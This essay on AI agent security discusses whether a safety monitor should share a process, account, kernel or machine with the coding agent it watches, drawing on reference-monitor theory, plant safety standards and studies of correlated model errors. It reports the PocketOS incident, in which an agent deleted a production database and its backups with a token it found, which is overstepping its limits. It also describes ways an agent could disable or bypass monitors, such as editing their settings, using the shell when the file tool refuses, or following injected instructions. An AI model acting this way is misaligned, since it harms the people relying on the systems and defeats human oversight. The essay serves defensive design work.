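# Should a safety monitor share a process and failure domain with the AI agent it watches?

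## The agent, its monitor and the three requirements of a reference monitor

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and calling services over a network. Developers call this software the *harness*. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that all the harnesses address safety and permissions in some way, but their approaches differ widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about 100 lines, limits only cost and the number of steps. OpenAI's Codex combines policy rules, a second language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, which is a restricted environment that the operating system enforces around a running program.

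A *monitor* is a component that observes an agent's actions and may block them. Where it runs determines whether the agent can interfere with it and whether one fault can stop them both. Security researchers worked out how to reason about interference in the early 1970s, with human users in mind, and 2026 papers on agents still use their terms.

### One command and the places to check it

For example, a coding agent might be working on a company's web application. It has a shell, which runs any text command it receives, a copy of the repository (the project's code and its history), and network access. It also has one production credential, a token stored in a file on the same machine, which the company's hosting provider accepts as proof of authority. The developer wants the agent to make a repair in the test environment. While working on it, the model chooses to delete a storage volume that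 holds the live customer database.

Something very similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. Its agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the hosting provider, Railway, whose account appears in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume with a single web request, sent with the ordinary command-line program curl. Nobody had told it to delete a database. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours; Railway later recovered the data.

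A model cannot delete anything by itself. In the running example, as at PocketOS, it produces a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives its arguments, here the shell and a curl command. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes this call as a proposal that the harness carries out. The paper treats every call as an untrusted request, because the model has been reading files and command output that other people may have written. The harness is the earliest place to check the call. It has the full command, the developer's request and the model's stated reason before the command runs.

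If the harness accepts the call, it starts the shell as a new program, and the shell starts curl. In Codex, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). While the command runs, its actions no longer pass through the harness. To read the token from its file or open a network connection, a program must make a *system call* to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A monitor can hold each system call until it decides whether to allow it, but these calls describe only low-level operations, such as opening a file or connecting to an address. Curl encrypts the request before passing it to the kernel, so the monitor can see where the request is going but not that it is a deletion.

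The traffic then leaves the machine. A *proxy* is a component that outgoing requests must pass through. If the company has set it up to decrypt the connection, it can read the request and refuse that specific deletion. A proxy can also keep the credential away from the agent. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a proxy holds the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issues narrower credentials inside it, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the host handles all of that machine's network packets and disk writes, so a monitor can also run on the host.

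The last place for a check is the provider's own service. Railway's API accepted the PocketOS request, as it would one from an automated deployment job, because the token was valid and covered the whole account. Railway's website would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, and Railway has since added the same delay to the API. A check at the service works however the agent reached the service, but the company that deploys the agent seldom controls it.

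A check in the harness alone can miss what a tool call does to the machine. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) built a tool called validate_patch that validates a patch and then silently deletes the group password file. Neither the call nor its output reveals the deletion. Two of the defences they tested inspect only prompts, calls and outputs, and both let it through. A third, which monitored events on the machine, flagged the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer holds system calls before the kernel executes them, so it blocked the deletion while letting the rest of the tool run. Across 340 attacks, it reduced the number that succeeded from 338 to 36. It also has the harness send the monitor each tool call and the model's reason for it, because a system call alone doesn't show its purpose.

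### What a process, an account, a kernel and a virtual machine separate

A *process* is a running program with its own memory, which the kernel stops other processes from accessing. This protection doesn't apply within a process, so a library that a program loads can read and overwrite the memory used by the rest of the program. A check inside the harness is therefore only as safe as everything else in the harness.

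The *user account* a process runs under determines which files it may open and which other processes it may stop. Two processes under the same account have separate memory, but either can normally kill the other and rewrite its configuration files. A monitor that runs as a separate process under the same developer account as the agent is therefore less protected from the agent than its separate memory suggests.

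The *kernel* enforces both of these separations, and every process on the machine depends on it. A *container* gives a group of processes a restricted view of files and the network, but they still share the machine's kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel controls every container that uses it. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel, run on a host by a program called a hypervisor. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel is still confined to the virtual machine unless the hypervisor also has a flaw.

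These barriers confine only what the operator runs inside them. Claude Code's shell sandbox is off by default, and when it is on it covers only shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic's documentation, file-editing tools run outside the sandbox under separate permission rules, while hooks (scripts that the harness runs at set moments) and local tool servers run with the user's full access. Bolin reports that Codex's sandbox likewise applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies. To confine everything in Claude Code together, an operator has to run the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox that wraps the entire process.

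### Failure domains and trust domains

A *failure domain* is the set of components that one fault can bring down together. A *trust domain* is the set of components that one party, here the agent, can read or alter once it controls any of them. Two components can be in separate failure domains and still share a trust domain, or the reverse.

Suppose the coding agent runs in a virtual machine and its monitor runs on the host server. A dead power supply would stop both, so they share a failure domain. But they have different trust domains, because even if the agent took complete control of its virtual machine, it could not edit the monitor without breaking the hypervisor.

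The monitor could instead run on a server in another city, with an administrator's key for that server stored in a file the agent can read. A single power cut or disk failure would not affect both machines, but the agent could switch the monitor off with one login command. The two components have separate failure domains but share a trust domain, and a network diagram would make this arrangement look safer than the previous one.

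Backups at PocketOS had the same weakness. A backup is meant to outlive the original, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the company's founder as saying that one call removed the database and all its volume-level backups. Abdelwahab makes the weaker claim that the deletion cascaded and made the backups appear unavailable. In both accounts, a deletion made with one token affected both the database and its backups.

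### The Anderson report

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, guards, locks and encrypted lines had kept outsiders away, and everyone inside was cleared for everything on the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel that studied the change, describes a user who has legitimate access, writes programs, and "can simply modify an operating system to by-pass or suspend security controls".

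The panel called this person the malicious user. Anderson (1972) explains in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that the term avoids fruitless argument over motives, since a foreign agent and a misguided employee call for the same defence. The danger depends on how much programming the user can do. Someone who can write in a full programming language has nearly every tool needed for a break-in. Restricting users to fixed queries reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because they can still probe the system with malformed commands and unexpected interruptions.

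The panel's answer was the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. The list is a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted kinds of use in the cells. In the coding agent's row, the cell for the production volume might contain "read" but not "delete". The report sets three requirements for any such mechanism.

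- It must be tamperproof. If the user can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs run with the check suspended, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. The panel put little weight on break-in exercises here, because a team that finds no hole has not shown that there is none.

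Later writers used the term *trusted computing base* for all the hardware and software whose failure would break the protection. The property behind the second requirement came to be called *complete mediation*. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which takes the principle from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act that bypasses it, which makes it hard to achieve.

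The report applies its requirements to the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III is counted as part of the mechanism, the mechanism contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several teams had also already broken into the system, so it failed the requirement to resist tampering.

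The panel deliberately set some problems aside by assuming that the system knows who each user is, that guards and locks work, and that the hardware runs properly or tolerates its own faults. The three requirements therefore concern the trust domain and barely address the failure domain. A monitor can meet all three and still crash, and the requirements don't specify whether the agent should then stop (fail-closed) or continue unchecked (fail-open).

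### Why the report describes an agent with a shell

An agent with a shell has the full programming ability that worried the panel. It can write a program in any language the machine supports and run it at once, usually under the account of a developer who may edit the monitor's settings. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code, if the sandbox's file restrictions are off and commands are approved automatically, a command can write to the settings file or to programs that run later, and so widen its own access next time.

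The panel's indifference to motive also applies to agents. An agent may follow instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, or it may misread its task, as the one at PocketOS apparently did. A monitor that relies on the agent's good behaviour fails in either case. Several Air Force users had written monitors of this kind, large software packages that sat between application programs and the operating system. Anderson judged that these gave some security where no programmer was hostile, but little where one was.

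Current agents fall short of complete mediation because they have several tools that do the same thing. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that a file write refused by the file tool can go through the shell instead. Size is also a problem. The largest harness that Barbaste and colleagues studied has about a million lines of code, several times as many as the operating system that the 1972 panel thought too long to verify. Putting the monitor inside such a harness adds the whole harness to the trusted computing base.

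Researchers disagree about whether that is acceptable. Joos and Pradel trust the harness, the kernel and the company that supplies the language model, but not the tools, so they keep AgentBouncer with the agent and run the tools in a separate container. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) treats the agent's runtime as compromised and confines it, and contrasts this with Sandlock, a Linux sandbox designed to trust the runtime that embeds it. Designing for a compromised runtime takes more work, but it is closer to assuming Anderson's malicious user. AgentBouncer departs from the 1972 requirements in another way, because a language model makes its harder decisions and nobody can yet analyse a language model completely enough to show that it will always decide correctly.

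### Four placements

The 1972 panel considered more than one location for the reference monitor. It proposed exploring a single secure operating system for all users and a control program that gives each user a virtual machine. It also recommended evaluating a design that spreads the operating system's functions over physically separate machines. An agent's monitor has four possible placements.

An *in-process guard* runs inside the harness's own program. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found permission checks of this kind embedded in the agent logic of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. A monitor in a *separate process* runs beside the harness on the same machine, often as a proxy. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents one such monitor, which every call to a tool server must pass through, as a reference monitor in the 1972 sense. A *boundary monitor* runs on the host,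 outside the agent's virtual machine. Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed this position for intrusion detection in 2003, and *Kairos* (2026) uses it to check everything an agent sends or receives. A monitor on *separate hardware* has its own processor and memory, so an agent in full control of its host would still have to get across the connection between them to reach the monitor.

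## Deciding what the monitor must survive and what independence is worth

Before choosing where to run the monitor, an operator has to decide what the agent might do to it. A monitor that only has to keep recording after the agent runs out of memory can run much closer to the agent than one that has to withstand the agent's attempts to switch it off. Separation also adds expense and delay, so the operator needs some estimate of how much protection it provides.

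### Four cases of rising severity

The mildest case is a crash. Suppose the coding agent loads a huge log file, the machine runs out of memory, and the kernel kills a process to free some. If it kills the harness, a guard running inside the harness stops too. Often this does no harm, because the agent can't propose more commands, but a command it has already started, such as a long database migration, can keep running unmonitored. If the monitor is a separate process on the same machine, the kernel may kill the monitor instead and leave the agent running without it.

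In the error case, the agent keeps working but does the wrong thing, as at PocketOS. It can also disable the monitor by accident. An agent that wants to free a network port might end every Python program on the machine, including a monitor written in Python. Since the agent isn't trying to disable the monitor, ordinary barriers such as a separate user account stop most of these accidents.

In the injection case, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, a code comment or a bug report, and the agent follows them. The attacker may know where a popular monitor keeps its settings and have the agent edit that file first. But they usually can't see the particular machine, and they can do only what the planted text can get the agent to do.

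In the full-privilege case, the agent may use every permission it has or can obtain against the monitor. It might read the monitor's configuration, try each credential it finds, and look for flaws in the kernel. The cause could be a model pursuing a goal its developers never intended or an attacker who has taken over the harness, but the defence is the same for both, as with Anderson's malicious user.

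A monitor that withstands an agent with full privileges can still fail in a crash. For example, a host-side monitor that shares the agent's power supply goes down with the agent when that supply fails. An operator therefore has to check each case separately.

### The doer and the checker

Engineers who build self-driving cars call a similar arrangement *doer/checker*. The doer is a complex component that does the useful work, such as planning a path through traffic. The checker is a simpler component that can veto the result, and the aim is to limit the most expensive safety engineering to the checker. In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe a version in which the checker uses its own sensor processing to work out which parts of the road are free. The car follows the doer's path only if the path lies entirely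 inside the free area.

Developers can use a thought experiment from this field to test whether the checker is the only safety-critical part. They assume that the doer knows the full design and acts as harmfully as it can, then ask whether it could cause an accident. If it could, the doer is safety-critical too, and they must either build it to the checker's standard or change the design. Anyone who objects that the doer would never behave that way needs strong evidence.

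For a coding agent, the doer is the model, the harness and every tool that the monitor's designers did not mean to trust. Many designs fail the test because the doer can overrule the checker, for example with a setting that skips approval. A monitor that gives weight to the model's explanation of a command, as AgentBouncer does, has a milder form of the same weakness. To apply the test, we have to assume that the explanation is the most misleading one the model could write.

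Other designs fail because they lack complete mediation, and a hostile agent will use whichever tool the checker doesn't cover. Having the checker confirm that the doer is healthy also does little, because a doer that passes its self-test or sends a regular heartbeat signal may be running as designed and still be doing something unsafe.

A simple checker also blocks some safe actions. It might keep a car so far from obstacles that the car can't enter a narrow alley. Mehmed and colleagues point out that a false alarm can be dangerous, because a car that brakes suddenly for no reason may be hit from behind. Similarly, an agent's monitor could cause harm by wrongly stopping a database migration halfway.

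### What the agent and the monitor may share

To apply the test, a designer has to know every way a problem could spread from the agent to the monitor. The table lists eleven things the two may share.

| Shared item | How one cause can reach both | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A crash or an overwritten variable in the harness also stops or changes the check | Does the check run in the same process as tools or plug-ins? |
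| User account | Ordinary commands can end the monitor or edit its files | What may the agent's account stop or write to? |
| Disk | The agent fills the disk and the monitor can't write its log | Does the monitor have reserved space? |
| Kernel | A kernel crash stops both, and a kernel exploit gives control of both | Does the monitor depend on the kernel that runs the agent's commands? |
| Credentials | The agent finds a key that lets it log in to the monitor | Can any secret within the agent's reach change the monitor? |
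| Network | An outage cuts the monitor off while the agent keeps working locally | What can the agent still do when it can't reach the monitor? |
| Power | A power cut stops both | Can jobs already sent to other machines continue? |
| Updates | One faulty or poisoned release changes both | Do the two receive updates from one source at one time? |
| Administrators | One stolen login, or one person's mistake, changes both | Can one person alter both without a second person's approval? |
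| Input text | One planted instruction or forged document misleads both | Does the monitor read any record that the agent's attacker could not have written? |
| Underlying model | The monitor misjudges the same situations as the agent | Has anyone tested the monitor on this agent's own mistakes? |

Losing the monitor causes harm only if something can still act afterwards. A shared power supply is therefore a fairly small danger, since a power cut normally stops the agent too. A shared disk is worse, because the agent may keep working long after the monitor has stopped recording.

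Two programs on separate machines can still be fooled by the same document, which is easy to overlook. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested language models that approve or block payments. Every attack that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved came through one source of evidence and fooled only the monitors that read that source. Three monitors that all read the same forged invoice amount to a single check. Giving each a different record, such as the invoice, the company's own list of suppliers and the supplier's website, protects more than adding a fourth model.

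### What a shared cause costs

Let *a* be the chance that a task leads to a harmful attempt, *m* the chance that a working monitor misses the attempt, and *s* the chance that the cause of the attempt also disables the monitor. There are two ways to suffer a loss. Either the cause disables the monitor, with probability *s*, or the monitor keeps working, with probability 1 − *s*, and misses the attempt. The loss rate is therefore

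loss rate = a × [s + (1 − s) × m]

Suppose that *a* is 0.001 and *m* is 0.01. With a fully independent monitor, *s* is 0 and the loss rate is 10 per million tasks. If *s* is 0.1, the rate rises to 109 per million. Switching to a detector that misses a tenth as many attempts then lowers the rate only to about 101 per million.

| Chance that the cause also disables the monitor (s) | Losses per million tasks, m = 0.01 | Losses per million tasks, m = 0.001 |
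|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 109 | 101 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the weaker detector, cutting *s* from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces losses from 109 to 20. The two terms are about equal when *s* is close to *m*. Money is better spent on separation when *s* is much larger than *m*, and on detection when *s* is much smaller.

*s* depends on which of the four cases the operator is considering. In the full-privilege case, an agent that shares a user account with its monitor can switch the monitor off before acting, so *s* is close to 1 and the quality of the detector hardly matters. In the error case, the same arrangement might have an *s* of a few per cent, since only some mistakes affect the monitor. It makes sense to work out each case separately, with its own *a*, and add the results.

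Reliability engineers call a similar quantity the *beta factor*, which *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines as the conditional probability that a common cause disables the other channels too. The formula here assumes that a disabled monitor lets everything through. If the agent stops whenever its monitor stops, *s* should include only causes that disable the monitor without stopping the agent.

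### How often language models make the same errors

The miss rate *m* can also hide a shared cause of failure. Developers usually measure it on a collection of harmful actions, but in use the monitor checks the harmful actions that one agent proposes. If the monitor runs on the same language model as the agent, or on one with similar training, it may misjudge exactly those actions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

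p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If an agent and its monitor are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 per cent of cases, so the monitor misses 10 per cent of the agent's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong in 4.2 per cent of cases and the monitor misses 42 per cent of the agent's errors. With a correlation of 0.26, it misses 33 per cent.

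Those two correlations come from the same paper, which covers 15 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. The researchers trained simple classifiers to judge whether a claim was true from each model's internal activations. Errors correlated at 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them, and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher across families. For individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent. An operator will therefore usually gain more by choosing a monitor for its accuracy and testing it alongside the agent than by choosing one from a different maker.

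Larger surveys also find that using models from different suppliers gives only partial independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so the problem may grow as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87 per cent agreement among failing models on questions about Colombian law. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5.

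Using a different model is still better than asking the same one twice. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, while thirty answers at the lower correlation were worth about 1.65. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

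Large panels of models run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Average correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models and found that every model failed on 5.2 per cent of them, more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations implied. That figure is based on only 17 problems.

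Most of these results come from exam-style questions, whereas an agent's monitor judges commands. Writing code is a little closer to that task. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote of five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

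Yang's experiment is the most relevant because it tested monitors on agent actions. Of the 1,119 actions, 560 should have been blocked. One monitor was a set of 174 text-matching rules and the others were language models. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions would together have missed 1.1 per cent if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2 per cent. The rules alone missed more, 13.4 per cent, but they worked better alongside one of those judges because their method was different. Together, the rules and that judge missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

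Yang also found that improving one monitor may add nothing to what the pair catches. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the language models had already caught nearly all of those actions, and the pack caught nothing that three judges together had missed. Nobody tried to evade the monitors in this experiment. On actions from areas that the rules did not target, the rule layer missed 52.9 per cent, and its errors were only about halfway between independent and fully shared.

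Choosing models by how they behave may work better than choosing by brand. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shrink their combined answers. Pairs whose answers compressed poorly together shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The benefit was modest. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

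Measuring the correlation between two safeguards' failures requires test attacks that defeat each of them, so it is harder when a safeguard is good. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a guard model that blocked 96 per cent of the attacks against one target, so its correlation with every other safeguard appeared to fall towards zero. A low measured correlation may therefore mean only that the test attacks were too weak.

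### A simple monitor that may be perfect

If two complex components can't be relied on to fail independently, one option is to make one of them very simple. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) analyzes the benefit of doing this, starting from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less.

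Multiplying the failure probabilities of two complex systems underestimates the chance that both fail, because some situations are harder than others and tend to defeat both. For a complex system A paired with a simple system B, Littlewood and Rushby kept the probability p(A) that A fails on a given demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. For B, they instead used the probability p(B) that it is *imperfect*, meaning that it contains any fault that would ever cause a critical failure.

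The derivation is short:

- If B is perfect, the whole system can't fail, so a failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
- Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
- Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B, the same on every demand, so it tells nobody whether A will fail on this one.
- The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the chance that the system fails on a demand is at most p(A) × p(B).

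This holds if the two probabilities are known, but assessors have to estimate them, and one misunderstanding of the system's purpose could make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for causes common to both systems, which gives a bound of C + (1 − C) × p(A) × p(B). In their example C is 0.00001, p(A) is 0.001 and p(B) is 0.01, for a total of about 0.00002. Lowering p(A) and p(B) to 0.0001 each would still leave the total at about 0.00001, because better components can't remove a shared cause, as with *s* in the earlier formula.

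They then extended the result to a system much more like an agent with a monitor, in which one component does all the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm when that work violates a safety property. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × P, where M is the rate of failures from mechanisms that both components share, such as sensors, F is the failure rate of the working component, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If M is small, a P of 0.001 cuts undetected failures about a thousandfold. False alarms need a separate calculation, since only the monitor can cause them.

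Two aircraft incidents in the paper show what can go wrong. In 2005 an Airbus A340 over Europe lost power in two engines whose tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel-control computer in charge could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. In doer/checker terms, the system ignored the checker because the doer appeared healthy.

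In 1997 the other aircraft, an Airbus A300, stalled and rolled so fast that a monitor treated the readings as faulty data. This caused an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen the wrong property to check, so even a flawless implementation would have done the same.

The result depends on several assumptions that an agent's monitor may not meet. The monitor must be simple enough that someone could credibly claim it is perfect, and a single failure in testing disproves that claim. Yang's rule layer is simple compared with a language model, but it doesn't qualify because it has known misses. A better candidate would be a narrow rule that refuses every deletion request to one hosting provider, applied where the monitor can read the full request.

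The proof also assumes that the monitor's perfection is fixed. If the agent can edit the monitor's rules, its next command may make a perfect monitor imperfect. The same event can then make the agent fail and the monitor imperfect, so the probabilities of the two can no longer simply be multiplied. A claim of this kind about an agent's monitor therefore requires the monitor to be both tamperproof and small, as Anderson specified.

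### What process plants separate, and the cap of 10

Chemical plants and refineries have a long-standing rule for this situation in IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. A *basic process control system* keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. A separate *safety instrumented system* acts only when a reading passes a limit, bringing the plant to a safe state, for example by closing a valve.

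In its guidance on the standard, The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) gives five reasons for keeping the two apart:

- Fewer faults in the control system can also affect the safety system.
- Engineers can change and maintain the control system freely.
- Assessors can validate the safety system more easily.
- The safety system is easier to protect from unauthorised access and cyberattack.
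- Designers and managers have less to analyse.

Only the first and fourth reasons concern failure and attack. The others concern the work needed to make changes, which is also high for a coding agent. If the monitor were part of the harness, a company that updates its harness every week would have to repeat its safety tests every week.

The standard, published in an identical national edition as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), also limits how much a company may rely on the control system itself for protection. Unless the company builds the control system to the safety standard, the *risk reduction factor* it claims for that system must be below 10, meaning it must assume the system will fail to prevent the accident more than one time in ten. One reason for caution, according to a note to the clause, is that the control system may have started the trouble.

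By analogy, an operator would credit a guard inside an agent's harness with a factor of less than 10, whatever its score in testing. In the running example, *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m* would then be above 0.1, which gives more than 100 losses per million tasks, close to the earlier result for *s* = 0.1. The cap is a convention for plants and was not derived from data on agents, but an operator who hasn't measured *s* can use it as a cautious starting point.

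Another clause covers parts shared by both systems. If a shared valve sticks, for example, it may cause a dangerous rise in pressure and also leave the safety system unable to relieve it. The standard lets a company share such a device only if the company first shows, through an analysis, that the overall risk is acceptable.

Plants have moved towards more sharing. The 61508 Association describes older designs in which the two systems had separate networks, workstations and often suppliers. Designs with separate controllers on a shared network are increasingly common, sometimes with one engineering workstation for both. A few plants run both functions in the same controller. The association accepts all of these in principle, but warns that cyber risk grows with integration and that one team may end up designing and maintaining both systems. It recommends separate documents and test procedures,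 and preferably separate teams.

### Where the comparison with agents weakens

Plant engineers can estimate how often common-cause failures will occur from the history of similar equipment, because the causes don't adapt to the defence. In the injection and full-privilege cases, someone or something may search for a route that disables the monitor, and an average over past failures would then underestimate *s*. Mehmed and colleagues likewise assume that the parts of their driving system fail independently and only one at a time, but an attacker who can reach two parts has no reason to attack only one.

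These calculations also need a stable range of demands, which agents lack. Littlewood and Rushby require any estimate of how often the complex component fails to come from tests that match real operation. A pressure vessel faces much the same dangers every year, but a coding agent may get a new tool, a new model and a new kind of task within a month. The miss rate of Yang's rule layer rose from 13.4 to 52.9 per cent on a less familiar set of actions, even without an attacker.

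Safe limits are also harder to write down. Excess pressure is dangerous whatever the operators intended, but deleting a storage volume may be a disaster or exactly what the developer asked for. A monitor that blocks every deletion can be simple enough to verify, but allowing only the deletions the developer wanted requires interpreting the task. At present that usually means using another language model, which may share errors with the agent.

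## Guards inside the agent's process

An in-process guard runs as part of the harness or as code the harness calls directly. No other monitor has better information, because the harness holds the developer's request, everything the model has read since, and the exact command about to run. But the guard works only when the harness calls it, and anything that can alter the harness can usually alter the guard too.

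### How a guard intercepts a call

Many harnesses let an operator attach hooks, which are scripts that run at events such as the start of a tool call or the end of a task. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a harness for personal assistants, says a hook may inspect, log, change or block the event. Claude Code, Cursor and the agent frameworks LangChain and CrewAI all have a hook that runs before a tool does. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) builds a permission check on these hooks, and the tool waits for the result. The harness runs the hook regardless of why the model proposed the call, so injected text that leads the model to try to delete something doesn't also switch off the check.

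A hook's code may run in its own process. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system in which agents improve programs. For each hook event, the host starts a short-lived process, passes it the details as text and reads its reply. Some of these hooks prevent the agents from reading the code that scores their work. A hook process has separate memory, but the harness still controls whether it starts. In Claude Code, the process also runs with the user's full access, so for most purposes it belongs to the same trust domain as the harness.

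A *library wrapper* replaces a function that the agent's program would normally call. The replacement runs a check and calls the original function if the check passes. With Yuan, Su and Zhao's *AEGIS* (2026), a developer adds two lines of Python, and the wrapper replaces the functions that receive the language model's replies.

A check can also sit inside a single tool. The file tool in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, compares the path of each write with the project folder and blocks any write outside it.

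### What a guard gains from being inside

Whether a tool call is safe can depend on what the agent has read beforehand. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads a confidential file and then calls its email tool. Nothing in the tool's name indicates a problem, and the same call would be harmless if the message drew only on public documents.

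The FORGE tool keeps a graph of the messages and tool results that may have influenced each action. It marks an event as tainted if the event is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. It traces confidential data in the same way, and the rule for this example blocks any external message that is both tainted and marked as depending on confidential data. To build this graph, a monitor must know what the model had read before each call, which the harness knows because it assembles the model's input. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, FORGE stopped attacks about as well as an existing information-flow defence, and its agents completed substantially more of their legitimate work.

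The argument for checking from the inside is older than language models. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) describes two drawbacks of giving a reference monitor its own address space, or separate range of memory. First, switching to the monitor and back takes time. Second, the monitor can check only events that cause such a switch, typically system calls, while many useful rules concern events that happen entirely within an application.

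An agent's tool may also do nothing except change data in the harness's memory, which gives a kernel monitor no system call to inspect. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) compared eight designs, ranging from no control to a monitor in the kernel. They concluded that a kernel monitor misses these internal actions, whereas a guard in the harness catches them.

Speed is a smaller advantage. A guard that decides within the harness avoids a trip to a server, but that trip is short compared with the time agents already take. AEGIS has a local server check every call, which added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 calls. One check in a hundred took more than 23.1 milliseconds. Language models commonly take between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice even the slowest checks. With a guard in the harness, the operator also has no extra service to install,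 and no network fault can cut the guard off while the agent keeps running.

Finally, a guard can check an action immediately before it happens, which leaves less time for a file to change between the check and the write. *Ring-0 by Default* found that Claude Code's built-in write tool refuses to overwrite a file that has changed since the agent last read it. The built-in write tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI had no such check, and neither did shell writes in any of the three agents. In 99 valid runs with a real model, the other party's edit survived every time because the model reread the file or only added to it, but a different model might not do this. A hook runs slightly earlier than a check inside the write tool, so another process has slightly more time to change the file before the write.

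### Actions that never reach the guard

A guard can act only on calls the harness passes to it. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. Guards in the harness cover the tool calls the harness dispatches. They miss file and network operations that the harness's own code performs directly, and anything a background process does after the call that started it returns.

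Every design except a kernel monitor misses three more paths: jobs the agent hands to the system's scheduler, requests it relays through another local program, and requests a tool server sends back to the harness. The researchers tested 4 of the 15 paths with real workloads, and the results matched their predictions. The rest of their findings come from analysing the designs.

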